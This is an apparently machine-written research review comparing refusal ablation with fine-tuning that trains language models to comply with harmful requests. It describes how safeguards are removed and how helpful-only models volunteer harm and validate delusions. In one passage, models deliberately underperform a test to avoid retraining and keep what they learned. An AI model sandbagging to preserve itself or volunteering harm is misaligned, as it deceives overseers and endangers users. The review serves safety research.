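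The size of the training steps matters too. Halloran's were ten times as large as those Bowen and colleagues used on open models, and larger steps made some of Joshi and colleagues' harmless runs so damaging. Harmful fine-tuning is also sensitive to step size. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that all 21 models they tested could become highly compliant while losing at most 10% of their score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When the researchers selected for harmfulness regardless of ability, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that training with a similar 2% share of harmful data left MMLU scores about the same in three of four OpenAI models.

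The 11.2-percentage-point gap between Halloran's two averages, 13.4% and 2.2%, includes the effects of the harmful answers, the book passages and the large training steps. If a copy trained on passages alone had lost 12%, the harmful answers would account for only about 1.4 points of the fine-tuned models' loss. If that copy had lost 3%, they would account for more than 10 points. The study cannot distinguish these cases, so it gives no estimate of how much the harmful answers themselves degraded the models.

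### How leftover refusals distort quality scores

Ablation left fewer refusals than fine-tuning in three models and more in the other three. The gap was largest in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which refused about twice as many requests after ablation as after fine-tuning.

Models often still refuse some requests after ablation, and how much they refuse is hard to predict. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compared older and newer releases in five pairs of models. After edits that remove refusal directions, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older one's to 37 points above it. One edited model refused more often than it had before the edit.

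Leftover refusals have little effect on Halloran's helpfulness scores, because those tests ask harmless questions and most of them are multiple choice. They matter a great deal for the quality of answers to harmful requests. If a refusal scores zero, the average over all requests is

Q = c × q,

where c is the share of requests that the model answers and q is the average quality of those answers. Qwen3-4B-Thinking answered 29.4% of requests after ablation and 65.2% after fine-tuning. If the answers of both copies had a quality of 0.8 out of 1, the overall scores would be 0.24 and 0.52, and the ablated copy would look less than half as competent. Even with perfect answers it could score no higher than 0.294, which the fine-tuned copy would reach with a quality of only 0.45.

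The bias is reversed in Llama-3.1-8B. The ablated copy answered 90.1% of requests and the fine-tuned copy 75.1%, so equally good answers would give them overall scores of 0.72 and 0.60. From the overall scores alone, a reader might conclude that fine-tuning had made the answers worse.

StrongREJECT's own score has this problem by design. Murphy and colleagues describe it as combining whether the model refused with ratings of how specific and convincing the answer is. The combined score is useful for estimating how much a model would help someone with harmful aims, but researchers comparing competence should report c and q separately.

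Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, do this with tasks whose answers they can check, such as mathematics problems that they had first taught a model to refuse. They record how often the model stops refusing, and then how often it is correct among the answers it gives. The second figure, compared with the accuracy of the model before it learned to refuse, shows whether competence survived. The same design would suit ablation, and it would avoid having to judge the quality of harmful text. (The verified harmful success rates in Kabir and Tiganj's study check correctness as well, but they are averages over all requests.)

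Looking only at answered requests introduces a smaller bias, because a model that refuses most requests may be answering the mildest or easiest ones, which would inflate its average quality. Researchers can reduce this bias by also comparing the two copies on requests that both answered. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking that set would be small, since the ablated copy answered only about 90 of StrongREJECT's roughly 300 requests.

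Halloran's refusal rates may count some poor answers as refusals. The rates come from an automatic grader whose score, according to Hossain and colleagues, combines compliance, specificity and convincingness. Halloran does not explain how he turned that score into a count of refusals. If the count includes vague or confused answers, it overstates refusal in the fine-tuned models, which are most likely to give such answers.

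### Whether poor answers are a sign of harmful intent

Of the six models, Halloran's two distilled models had the most similar refusal rates after ablation and after fine-tuning. The Llama refused 26.2% of requests after ablation and 21.7% after fine-tuning, and the Qwen refused 26.5% and 28.8%. The difference on TruthfulQA nearly disappears in these two models, where the fine-tuned copies' error rates were only 0.7 and 0.9 points higher than the ablated copies', well within chance. An analyst who used ablation as the baseline would find no learned untruthfulness in either model, although both fine-tuned copies were clearly less accurate than the originals.

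The same two pairs remain far apart on tests that require writing. The fine-tuned Llama made errors on TofuEval 91.3% of the time, compared with 22.7% for the ablated copy, and the fine-tuned Qwen scored less than half as high on IFEval as its ablated copy. Lost refusals cannot explain these gaps, since compliance was about equal. Training on book passages could, because it changes how a model writes more than which multiple-choice answers it selects. Hostility would not obviously make a model so much worse at summarizing council meetings without also making it choose false answers on TruthfulQA more often than the ablated copy.

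Harmful behavior can also appear without a detectable loss of knowledge, as *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* found in models trained on insecure code. Halloran's fine-tuned models all lost between 4.6 and 10.8 points on MMLU, but he did not test whether they produced harmful content without being asked. Using low scores to identify models with a harmful disposition would therefore miss some of them, and could wrongly flag others that had only been trained on novels.

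Poorer answers therefore cannot be used to identify harmful intent, at least when a benchmark records only whether an answer is wrong. TofuEval counts an invented claim about a parking budget the same as one that could lead a resident to miss a safety notice. To detect a tendency toward harmful errors, researchers would have to count such errors separately and compare the harmfully trained model with a copy trained only on the passages.

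## Volunteered harm and self-description in helpful-only models

Because poor answers do not reveal harmful intent, researchers also look at what a model says when nobody has asked for harm, and at how it describes itself. Sosis, Khursheed and Roger (2026) ran such tests in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* on helpful-only models, which are meant to comply with every request, even harmful ones. Developers use these models to measure dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, where an ordinary chat model would often refuse. The study includes both an ablated model and models trained to comply, so its results can be used to compare removing refusal with teaching compliance.

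### The models and their results

Sosis and colleagues tested five existing models. One is an ablated version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Another is Jinx-32B, a public helpful-only version of the older Qwen3-32B. The other three are helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also trained their own versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, first with a simple method that only discouraged refusal and then with methods that also taught the model a character.

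The researchers measured volunteered harm with tests that included Betley and colleagues' eight questions, and they measured harmful compliance with StrongREJECT. After a model gave a harmful answer, they questioned it about what it had done. They also tested whether the models went along with delusions that users expressed. The table describes the results when the models reasoned before answering. A dash means the researchers did not single out the model for that behavior.

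| Model | Volunteered harm | Harmful compliance | Regret after complying | Validates delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Some | Almost complete | – | Yes |
| Jinx-32B | Often severe | Almost complete | Often | Yes |
| Helpful-only Sonnet 4 | Some, much rarer than in Jinx | Almost complete | – | Yes |
| Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 | – | Often refuses | Often | – |
| Helpful-only Opus 4.5 | – | Sometimes refuses | – | Yes |
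| Trained against refusal | Some, generally growing during training | High | Very often | Yes |
| Also trained on a character | Low | High | Much less often | Often |

Jinx gave the most alarming answers. They suggested dangerous or criminal acts, expressed a wish for world domination, and occasionally cited invented system instructions to disregard human laws and values. Sonnet 4's answers were much milder. They mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions or safety filters so that the model could help users better, which is a natural extension of training never to refuse.

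Whether such a wish counts as volunteered harm depends on the rubric. Wang and colleagues would not count it, since their definition excludes a mere desire for more power. Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuned models with nearly equal misalignment rates on the eight questions could still differ greatly in deception, dangerous content and the other behaviors in EMERGE. A single overall rate would therefore not distinguish a model that wants fewer filters from one that recommends crime.

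Sonnet 4.5 seems to volunteer little harm, but it also refuses many harmful requests. Its low rate of volunteered harm may therefore reflect residual refusal, and the model cannot serve as an example of full compliance without harmful intent.

### Why Jinx is not a match for the ablated model

Zhao and Dong (2025) present their *Jinx* models as an unconstrained baseline for observing a model's authentic behavior without alignment. On 100 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 89% in Qwen3-32B to 0% in its Jinx version. The instruction-following score fell only from 70.9% to 70.0%, while accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.6% on graduate-level science questions and from 87.1% to 80.1% on mathematics. General capability losses of this size are a poor explanation for outputs that express a wish to rule the world.

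However, these scores do not make Jinx a pure example of non-refusal. Zhao and Dong describe their recipe as relatively simple but do not disclose it, and it could have included harmful answers in a particular style or rewards with side effects. Unless Qwen3-32B already had such attitudes and its refusals hid them, the recipe must have added something besides compliance.

The ablated Qwen complies about as readily as Jinx and volunteers less severe harm, but the difference in harm may not measure that addition, because the two began as different models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B belongs to a later generation than Qwen3-32B and has a different architecture, in which only part of the network processes each token. Developers also change a model's training between generations, which can change how it handles sensitive subjects. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked smaller Qwen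 models 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen3-8B refused four, while two Qwen3.5 models refused none and gave answers that followed the government's line more closely.

If Jinx volunteered harm in 20% of its answers, the ablated Qwen3.5 in 4%, and an ablated Qwen3-32B in 15%, Jinx's training would account for only 5 of the 16 points between Jinx and the ablated Qwen3.5. Jinx should therefore be compared with an ablated Qwen3-32B, and the ablated Qwen3.5 with a trained copy of the same model, such as the one Sosis and colleagues made.

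### Three versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B

The ablated version and the version trained against refusal both start from the original Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. To train the latter, Sosis and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on examples of compliance with harmful requests, then reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. They mixed in mathematics problems to preserve the model's abilities.

Both altered versions complied with harmful requests, and both volunteered some harm. This was expected of the version trained on harmful answers. The ablated version's volunteered harm complicates its use as a baseline, because comparing the trained version against it can understate the effect of that training.

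The harm that the ablated model volunteers might have three sources. The original model may already have volunteered it at the same rate. The original may instead have had the same tendency but refused the prompts that would have revealed it, so that ablation only exposed it. Or ablation may have created the tendency, perhaps by removing something besides refusal that had limited harmful answers.

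The original model's own rate of misaligned answers separates the first source from the other two. Sosis and colleagues call the ablated Qwen "somewhat misaligned", which judges that model on its own, but a baseline has to measure how much it differs from the original. Domingues and colleagues define emergent misalignment in this way, counting only an increase over the starting model on identical prompts.

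The benign controls cannot be used to estimate how often the original models volunteered harm. To make the controls, Sosis and colleagues repeated the supervised training with the same amount of harmless data instead of the harmful-compliance data. Harmful compliance stayed low, and the researchers saw no egregious misalignment. But harmless training can remove misalignment, as it did in Wang and colleagues' retraining experiments, so the original models may have volunteered more harm than the controls did.

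The control, a supervised fine-tuning run on harmless data, is more informative about the trained version. Fine-tuning alone did not make the models volunteer serious harm, so the harmful-compliance data mattered. But the main training also included reinforcement learning, which the control did not, so some of the trained models' misalignment could come from that stage.

### Attitudes that survive the loss of refusal

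Ablation can expose an attitude that a model already had, for example on political questions. Qwen models learn not to discuss certain subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. In reply to a reader, Sosis and colleagues reported how often answers to questions on such subjects were either refusals or followed the government's framing. Their figures imply the following division.

| Model | Reasoning first | Refused | Pro-government | Neither |
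|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5 | Yes | 21.0% | 72.5% | 6.5% |
| Ablated Qwen3.5 | Yes | 0.0% | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Original Qwen3.5 | No | 20.0% | 79.5% | 0.5% |
| Ablated Qwen3.5 | No | 0.0% | 91.5% | 8.5% |

With reasoning, ablation raised the share of pro-government answers by 24 points. Someone who counted only those answers might conclude that the edit had made the model more loyal to the government. But the original could not express its attitude in the answers it refused to give. If ρ is the refusal rate and a is the share of pro-government answers among the questions that the model does answer, the overall share is

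p = (1 − ρ) × a.

For the original model with reasoning, ρ is 0.21 and p is 0.725, so a is 0.725 / 0.79, or about 0.918. If ablation had removed the refusals and left a unchanged, p would have risen to 91.8%, which accounts for 19.3 of the 24 points. The remaining 4.7 points may be due to chance, or the original may have refused the questions on which its answers would have been most one-sided. Without reasoning, the same calculation predicts 99.4%, but the ablated model reached only 91.5%, so ablation seems to have softened the attitude slightly in that case.

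Ablation could also expose volunteered harm that refusals had hidden. For example, a model might refuse to say what it would do as ruler of the world, then give an unpleasant answer once it can no longer refuse. Researchers can check this by counting how often the original model refuses the eight questions. If it rarely refuses, hidden answers cannot explain much of the ablated model's misalignment.

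*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) found a similar pattern in a newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The original refused 23 of 27 questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the ablated version refused none. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, also asked both versions to judge pairs of opposing statements about Taiwan and 1989. He scored each pair as the probability of "yes" to the statement on Taiwan's side minus the probability of "yes" to the one on Beijing's side. An average of 1 would mean complete agreement with Taiwan's side, and −1 would mean complete agreement with Beijing's.

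Ablation raised this average by 0.30 in Traditional Chinese characters, 0.25 in Simplified characters and 0.38 in English, which is a real change of stance. However, the ablated model still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with probabilities of 0.77, 0.98 and 0.80 respectively, down from 0.92, 1.00 and 0.90. The edited file also stored 89 of its 144 replaced matrices at a higher numerical precision, so part of the shift may be unrelated to the refusal direction.

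Frank reports that ablation produced accurate answers in three of four models, but he removed a different direction from the one found by comparing harmful and harmless requests. He compared activations on politically sensitive questions with activations on similar questions about other subjects. In most of the models he examined, this political direction was almost perpendicular to the safety direction. Removing the safety direction would therefore leave most of the political signal in place, which is consistent with the ablated Qwen still repeating the official line.

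The improvement in accuracy was also small. Frank had people classify 32 answers from before the political edit and 32 from after. Accurate answers rose from 15 (46.9%) to 17 (53.1%), and evasive answers fell from six to four. The three successful models could often answer accurately without any edit, so Frank's experiment is better evidence that these models retain the knowledge than that ablation makes it accessible.

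In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the political edit led to 39% of answers naming the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen, and another 20% giving a wrong date. Only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model stores factual knowledge along the same direction as its censorship. The strength of the edit suggests another possible cause. His formula is

h′ = h − α(v·h)v,

where v is the political direction. Setting α to 1 would remove the component along v, but Frank used values from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B. At α = 8, an activation that extends 2 units along v ends up extending −14 units, so the edit pushes it far to the opposite side. An activation that unusual could confuse a model even if v carried no facts. Frank points out that removing the safety direction produced no wrong events, but political questions may extend less along that direction, and the same α would then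 disturb them less.

Training against refusal changed the political answers in a way that ablation did not. Sosis and colleagues used only English training data that included nothing about Chinese censorship, but their trained Qwen models refused fewer of the sensitive questions, even in Chinese, and in some cases gave fewer pro-government answers. Compliance training can therefore change the attitudes a model expresses on topics the training did not cover, and the change is not necessarily toward harm.

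### Regret after complying

A model that has lost only its refusals should keep its values, so it may disown a harmful answer when a user asks about it, while a model that has learned harmful intent should stand by the answer. Sosis and colleagues found that Jinx often called its own harmful answers inappropriate, and that their models trained against refusal did so very often. The researchers conclude that these models had not learned helpful-only behavior deeply.

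Jinx's answers to one set of questions included a wish for world domination, but its answers to another included apologies for helping with harm. Those apologies are hard to reconcile with a consistently malicious character. Jinx may have several loosely connected habits, which would fit the evidence that models trained on insecure code lose some of the distinctions between characters.

A model might also apologize because the user's question prompts it to. Asking a model how it feels about its last answer implies that something was wrong with the answer, and models that go along with delusions might go along with that hint too. Asking the same question after harmless answers would help test this, because a model that apologizes for something like a pancake recipe is probably just agreeing with the user.

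Regret is an even less reliable test for ablated models, since the edit may affect a model's ability to disown an answer. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) studies replies that someone else has begun for the model, called prefills. The researchers asked models whether they had intended what they said, and measured the gap

Δ = P(claims the answer | no prefill) − P(claims the answer | prefill).

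A large gap means a model disowns planted answers more often than its own. In Gemma-3-27B, the gap averaged 17.6 percentage points after removing a random direction and 2.4 after removing the refusal direction. The refusal direction seems to help this model recognize that an answer does not fit its usual behavior. In Qwen3-14B, however, removing a random direction narrowed the gap about as much as removing the refusal direction did, so the effect is not specific to refusal in every model.

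Sosis and colleagues place the copy of Qwen3.5 trained against refusal in the group that expressed regret very often, but they do not single out the ablated copy for regret. Ablation removing part of the signal that a model uses to disown an answer is a simpler explanation for this difference than the ablated model being more comfortable with harm. Regret after harmful training is therefore some evidence against learned harmful values, but the absence of regret after ablation is not evidence for them.

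Sosis and colleagues also looked for signs of distress inside their Qwen3-30B-A3B models. They had the model write short stories about different emotions and found the direction in its activations for each one. They then compared answers to a harmless question with answers to the same question with an added sentence revealing a harmful purpose. The "guilty" and "desperate" directions were stronger in answers to the harmful version, but "calm" was generally still stronger. These results fit the calm tone of the text and give no sign of strong hidden distress. The increase in "guilty" and "desperate" also suggests that the trained models still responded differently to harmful requests while complying with them.

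### Obedience, agreement and warmth

Sosis and colleagues gave the models a system prompt telling them to refuse harmful requests. A model that simply follows instructions should obey this prompt. Most of the existing helpful-only models kept complying with harmful requests, although they could follow other system prompts. The models trained only against refusal also obeyed the refusal prompt poorly.

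A broken refusal mechanism explains failure on this test at least as well as harmful intent does. An ablated model may understand the instruction but lack the signal that normally turns recognition of harm into a refusal. Ko's ablated Qwen3.8, for example, closely followed instructions about its opinions. A four-sentence system prompt stating Taiwan's position raised its sovereignty scores from between −0.15 and 0.20 to between 0.93 and 0.97. Ablation also does not always stop a model from obeying a safety prompt. Arditi and colleagues' ablated Llama-2 refused most harmful requests under its default system prompt.

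Success would be more informative, because a model that complies by default but refuses when told to still has a working refusal mechanism, and its compliance looks like obedience. A model with harmful aims would be unlikely to give them up because of one line of instructions, although it could hide them.

Both trained and ablated models, including Jinx and the ablated Qwen, tended to validate delusions. Sosis and colleagues suggest that training a model not to refuse harmful requests can also lead it to accept absurd statements. Training cannot explain the ablated model's behavior unless the original Qwen3.5 already agreed with delusional users about as often.

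Ko provides direct evidence that ablation can increase agreement. He compared the original and ablated versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt in Traditional Chinese. After ablation, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.22 to 0.51 when he asked whether Taiwan is a country, and from 0.42 to 0.60 when he asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The model had become more likely to agree with either side. This did not happen in Qwen3.8, where agreement with Beijing's statements fell. Still, the Bolt result is a good reason to run any test of agreement on an ablated copy before attributing the agreement to harmful training.

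A helpful-only model may also lose some warmth. In one test, users mentioned a bereavement or a breakup and then asked about something else. The original safety-trained models almost always expressed sympathy, but many helpful-only models just answered the question. A system prompt that emphasized compassion partly restored the sympathy. This coldness is a change of persona, but it does not imply a wish to hurt the user. An examiner who graded only for kindness might mistake it for hostility.

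### Unprompted harm from OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o

Compliance training can lead a model to volunteer serious harm without giving it a broadly hostile character, as happened with OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o. OpenAI left refusals on safety topics out of the model's training data, then used a reward that favored answering every query. Before any further fine-tuning, 7% of the model's answers to Wang and colleagues' 44 prompts counted as misaligned.

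About half of these answers recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. Most of the others were unrequested insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. A few prompts could account for the whole 7% score. If all 44 prompts counted equally, a model would reach that score by giving such answers every time to about three prompts and never to the rest.

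A model that had only lost its refusals would likely show this kind of narrow pattern, since its failures should cluster around users who are in distress or asking about danger. But missing refusals do not explain why the model brought up suicide when the user had not. Wang and colleagues mention that OpenAI had trained the model to answer requests for cruel insults and for instructions for self-harm and other dangerous activities. The model apparently offered such content to people who had not asked for it.

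This may not be emergent misalignment as Domingues and colleagues define it, because their definition requires both the prompt and the harmful content to lie outside the subject of the training, and here only the users' questions did. The definition is useful for studying surprising generalization, but the distinction makes no difference to the person who receives such an answer. An ablated GPT-4o would show whether the original model already had this tendency behind its refusals. Without that test, the training on harmful answers is the more likely source, because its content matches the harm so closely.

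Later fine-tuning on some harmless datasets of human-written text raised the helpful-only model's misalignment score to as much as three times its original level. Most of the additional harmful answers were of the same kinds as before. Harmless data that have no such effect on an ordinary chat model may strengthen harmful behavior that a helpful-only model already has, so the benign control has to start from the same helpful-only model.

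### Who wrote the training answers

Models trained on equally harmful answers can still differ in how much harm they volunteer. Sosis and colleagues found this when they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B separately on three models' answers to the same harmful requests, keeping only answers that a grader judged harmful. Some of the source models were helpful-only, and the others were safety-trained models that the researchers had jailbroken.

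The requests cannot explain the difference, and the grader had classed all of the answers as harmful. The remaining possible explanations are the answers' detail, tone or apparent attitude, or how far they depart from Qwen's own way of writing. The researchers describe these experiments as cursory and draw no conclusion about which property matters. A reader reported informally below their post that training on enthusiastic or openly obedient answers raised misalignment far more than training on neutral ones.

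If that report is right, a dataset of harmful answers teaches a model at least two things, to answer the request and to express a particular attitude about doing so, and researchers can vary these separately. Comparing the trained model with an ablated one shows only their combined effect. Training two copies of a model on the same harmful information, one with neutral answers and one with eager ones, would isolate the effect of the attitude.

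The starting model also affects how much misalignment results. Sosis and colleagues found that training against refusal often caused more misalignment in base models than in safety-trained chat models. Existing safety training may give a model a stable character that persists even when it learns to comply. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with bad advice, previous safety training made little difference to misalignment from supervised fine-tuning but reduced misalignment from reinforcement learning.

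### Compliance without the hostile character

The strongest evidence that compliance and harmful intent can occur separately is the character training that Sosis and colleagues added to their method. They adapted it from *Open Character Training* (2025), in which Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on written descriptions of eleven personas, some caring or humorous and one malevolent. The training had little or no effect on the models' general ability.

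Sosis and colleagues wrote a constitution describing a model that complies with harmful requests but otherwise behaves well. In one method, they trained on conversations about the constitution together with the harmful-compliance and mathematics data. During reinforcement learning, they used a second model to check whether answers followed the constitution. The other method added training on synthetic documents based on the constitution, after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning.

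Both methods reduced volunteered harm compared with training against refusal alone, and harmful compliance stayed high. The models were also more likely to follow a system prompt instruction to refuse, and they expressed less regret. When asked about their harmful answers, the models trained on documents usually said they had no feelings or ethical qualms about them. They still validated delusions, even though part of the training was meant to prevent it.

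The probability example from the insecure-code experiments suggests why a method can preserve learned compliance with harmful requests without preserving learned harmful intent. Suppose that a malicious character and a character that complies on principle would each give a requested harmful answer 90% of the time, and a harmless assistant 1% of the time. A few harmful training answers practically rule out the harmless assistant but leave the odds between the other two unchanged. If those odds were even at first, the malicious character ends up with half of the probability. If training on a constitution has made the principled character 50 times as likely as the malicious one, the malicious character ends up with about 2%.

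On this account, harmful-compliance data are ambiguous evidence about what kind of character is answering, and the rest of the training settles the question. Training a model only against refusal provides little evidence against a malicious character, so some volunteered harm is unsurprising. The account is only an analogy for what fine-tuning does, however. It is also consistent with the results that the harmful answers push every model toward malice and the constitution fully offsets that push. In either case, researchers cannot treat compliance training as training in harmful intent. They have to measure a compliance-trained model's volunteered harm separately, as they would for an ablated model.

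Character training might also hide misalignment behind a trigger, as other remedies did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. To test this, Sosis and colleagues gave their models harmful requests from StrongREJECT before asking them about seeking power. The models trained on documents became slightly more misaligned afterward, but remained much less misaligned than other helpful-only models. A less formal search found no reliable trigger. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Dubiński and colleagues also found that triggers can be hard to predict. However, the models volunteered more harm when they answered without reasoning first.

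The models trained on documents also deliberately underperformed on a test, a problem that conversational questions would miss. Sosis and colleagues gave them simple arithmetic and information that a high score would lead to retraining. They underperformed on purpose much more often than the original models or the other helpful-only versions did. Usually this was to protect a goal assigned in the system prompt, but occasionally they had no assigned goal and made one up in their reasoning, such as getting deployed or keeping what they had learned. Since nobody had asked for the invented goals, these cases should count as volunteered harm under the definition used for it, even though the same models gave few harmful answers in conversation.

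## What ablation changes in tasks that involve no refusal

The baseline rests on the assumption that ablation removes a model's refusals and changes nothing else. If so, the original and ablated models should behave alike on any task that the original never refuses. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with stock market bets and found consistent differences between the two.

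### 21,600 bets on Polish shares

Fafuła runs a simulated investment fund in which language models discuss shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. He saved the briefings and debate transcripts for 60 companies over 18 weeks in 2026, then gave the same material to the original and ablated versions of Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model played the fund's research director and had to bet on whether a share would rise or fall. It also gave a confidence score from 0 to 1, chose a time horizon of one, two or four weeks, and wrote one sentence criticising its decision. He ran every decision five times, so each model made 60 × 18 × 5 = 5,400 bets.

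The original models did not refuse in any of their 10,800 decisions. Weekly share prices are close to unpredictable, so a consistent difference between two versions of a model reflects an inclination rather than better forecasting.

| Measure | Change in Gemma after ablation | Change in Qwen after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
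| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 words (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
| Concessions per 100 words | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. Fafuła calculated them by resampling whole weeks, because shares in the same week respond to the same news.

He had predicted the rise in optimism in a plan registered before he collected the data. The Warsaw index gained 15.4% over the period, but that does not explain the difference, since both versions of each model read the same evidence. Even in weeks when the index fell, the ablated Gemma bet on a rise 9.0 percentage points more often than the original, and the ablated Qwen 10.3 points more often. The original models had also answered every question, so the difference does not come from ablation revealing answers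 that refusals had concealed, as it partly did on the political questions that Sosis and colleagues asked.

Ablation moved the two models' stated confidence in opposite directions. Gemma's average hardly changed, but the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%, while Qwen became clearly more confident. Fafuła argues that if ablation had merely removed inhibitions, both models should have become more confident. The ablated Gemma acted no less decisively than before, since repeated decisions agreed 91% to 95% of the time in all four models.

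His other two registered predictions fared worse. One was that ablation would reduce the share of decisions with a confidence of 0.45 or less. Such decisions made up no more than 0.2% of the total in any model, so the test could show very little. When Fafuła raised the cutoff to 0.60 after seeing the data, the share rose in Gemma, contrary to the prediction.

The other prediction was that the ablated models would express less doubt in their self-criticism. Fafuła had promised to fix the list of doubt words before the run but compiled it afterwards. Both ablated models used fewer words about risk and uncertainty but more concessions such as "although". If the list includes both kinds of word, the doubt score falls by 1.17 in Qwen but rises by 0.43 in Gemma. The drop in words about risk and uncertainty is therefore an exploratory result that needs to be repeated with a fixed list.

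General damage to the models does not obviously explain the shifts. Every model always produced output in the required format, and Qwen scored the same on simple instruction-following checks before and after ablation. But Qwen scored at or near 100% both times, so the checks could have missed subtler damage. Gemma did worse on one check after ablation, as the share of its answers that gave a concrete price or level that would change its conclusion fell from 95% to 85%.

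Fafuła acknowledges that the optimism may be general positivity or agreeableness, unrelated to finance. This is plausible, because Ko's ablated Nemotron model became more likely to say "yes" to either side of a political dispute. Reversing half of the questions, to ask whether a share will fall, would help distinguish optimism about shares from a tendency to agree.

The study covers one task, in Polish, with one ablated copy of each model. Its intervals account for variation between weeks but not between ablations, so a different ablation of Qwen might not raise the model's confidence. Fafuła attributes the opposite shifts to differences between the original models because the same person ablated both. That is reasonable, but two ablations are too few to rule out that one of them was unusual.

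### Why a downloaded model needs checking

Fafuła downloaded ablated copies made by a member of the open-model community. The first run with the ablated Gemma went wrong because of its chat template, the small file that turns the system prompt and the user's messages into the single text that the model processes. The template was an older one that mishandled the format of his messages. It wrapped the system prompt in stray brackets and replaced line breaks with visible codes, so the original and ablated versions of Gemma received different prompts.

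He discarded the run and collected all 5,400 decisions again with the original model's template. To confirm the fix, he compared each prompt's token count with the count for the original model. The ablated Qwen also came with a different template, but that template produced identical text for these messages.

An earlier pilot had a separate fault, because its two models had been quantized (stored at lower precision to save memory) in different ways. Its ablated model seemed to have lost its low-confidence answers, whereas the clean Gemma comparison showed more of them after ablation. Ko's study had a similar problem, since its ablated Qwen3.8 also differed from the original in numerical precision.

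Faults like these are dangerous in a control because they look like effects of ablation. A different prompt format could change how often a model refuses, how it describes itself and how well it answers. Researchers who download an ablated model should at least confirm that it receives the same tokens and uses the same numerical precision as the original.

They can also check what kind of edit the file contains. For the weight edit that removes one direction r,

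W′ − W = −r(rᵀW),

so every column of the difference between the edited and original matrices is a multiple of r. With r = (0.6, 0.8) and W equal to the identity matrix, the columns of the difference are −(0.36, 0.48) and −(0.48, 0.64), which are −0.6 and −0.8 times r. Apart from rounding, the same r should appear in every edited matrix. An edit that removes several directions leaves a few shared vectors instead of one. If the differences do not fit either pattern, someone may have trained the model further, possibly on harmful answers, and it would no longer be a control that has learned nothing from harmful text.

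### Why TruthfulQA scores fall

Arditi and colleagues found that ablation lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA in all 13 of their models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and by 3.2 on average. In each of the five model families, larger models lost less. In Qwen, for example, the loss shrank from 4.6 points at 1.8 billion parameters to 1.4 at 72 billion.

Wollschläger and colleagues measured the same loss in seven models and compared the standard refusal direction with the one they had optimized for fewer side effects.

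| Model | Original | Standard direction removed | Optimized direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Larger size did not reduce the loss here, since the largest Qwen lost 7.5 points and the smallest lost 3.6. The optimized direction reduced the loss in every model, but none returned to its original score. Both edits stop refusals about equally well, so removing refusal did not require losing the points that the optimized direction saved. The remaining loss of 1.8 to 4.4 points might be unavoidable when refusal is removed, or a better search might reduce it further.

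Ablation could lower these scores by erasing knowledge. The small changes on MMLU and similar tests are evidence against this, although those tests include few questions about popular misconceptions. It is also unclear why facts about myths in particular would lie along the refusal direction.

Arditi and colleagues favor a different explanation. TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so a model without refusal may handle them differently. One question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise. The ablated version wrote that there was no definitive proof, then listed reasons why governments might hide the truth. Ablation may have left the model's knowledge intact but made it more likely to go along with a falsehood.

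Research on how models admit ignorance makes this more plausible. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, one asks for something harmful, and two are answerable versions of these. They computed one direction for refusals from ignorance and another for refusals on safety grounds. Across three chat models and three further-trained copies, the highest cosine similarity between the two directions at any layer ranged from 0.70 to 0.79.

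If the safety direction in that study matched the one that ablation removes, deleting it would leave the ignorance direction with about 61% to 71% of its length (√(1 − 0.79²) to √(1 − 0.70²)). By comparison, the harmfulness direction in Llama 2 would keep more than 99%. An ablated model might then be less inclined to answer that nobody knows.

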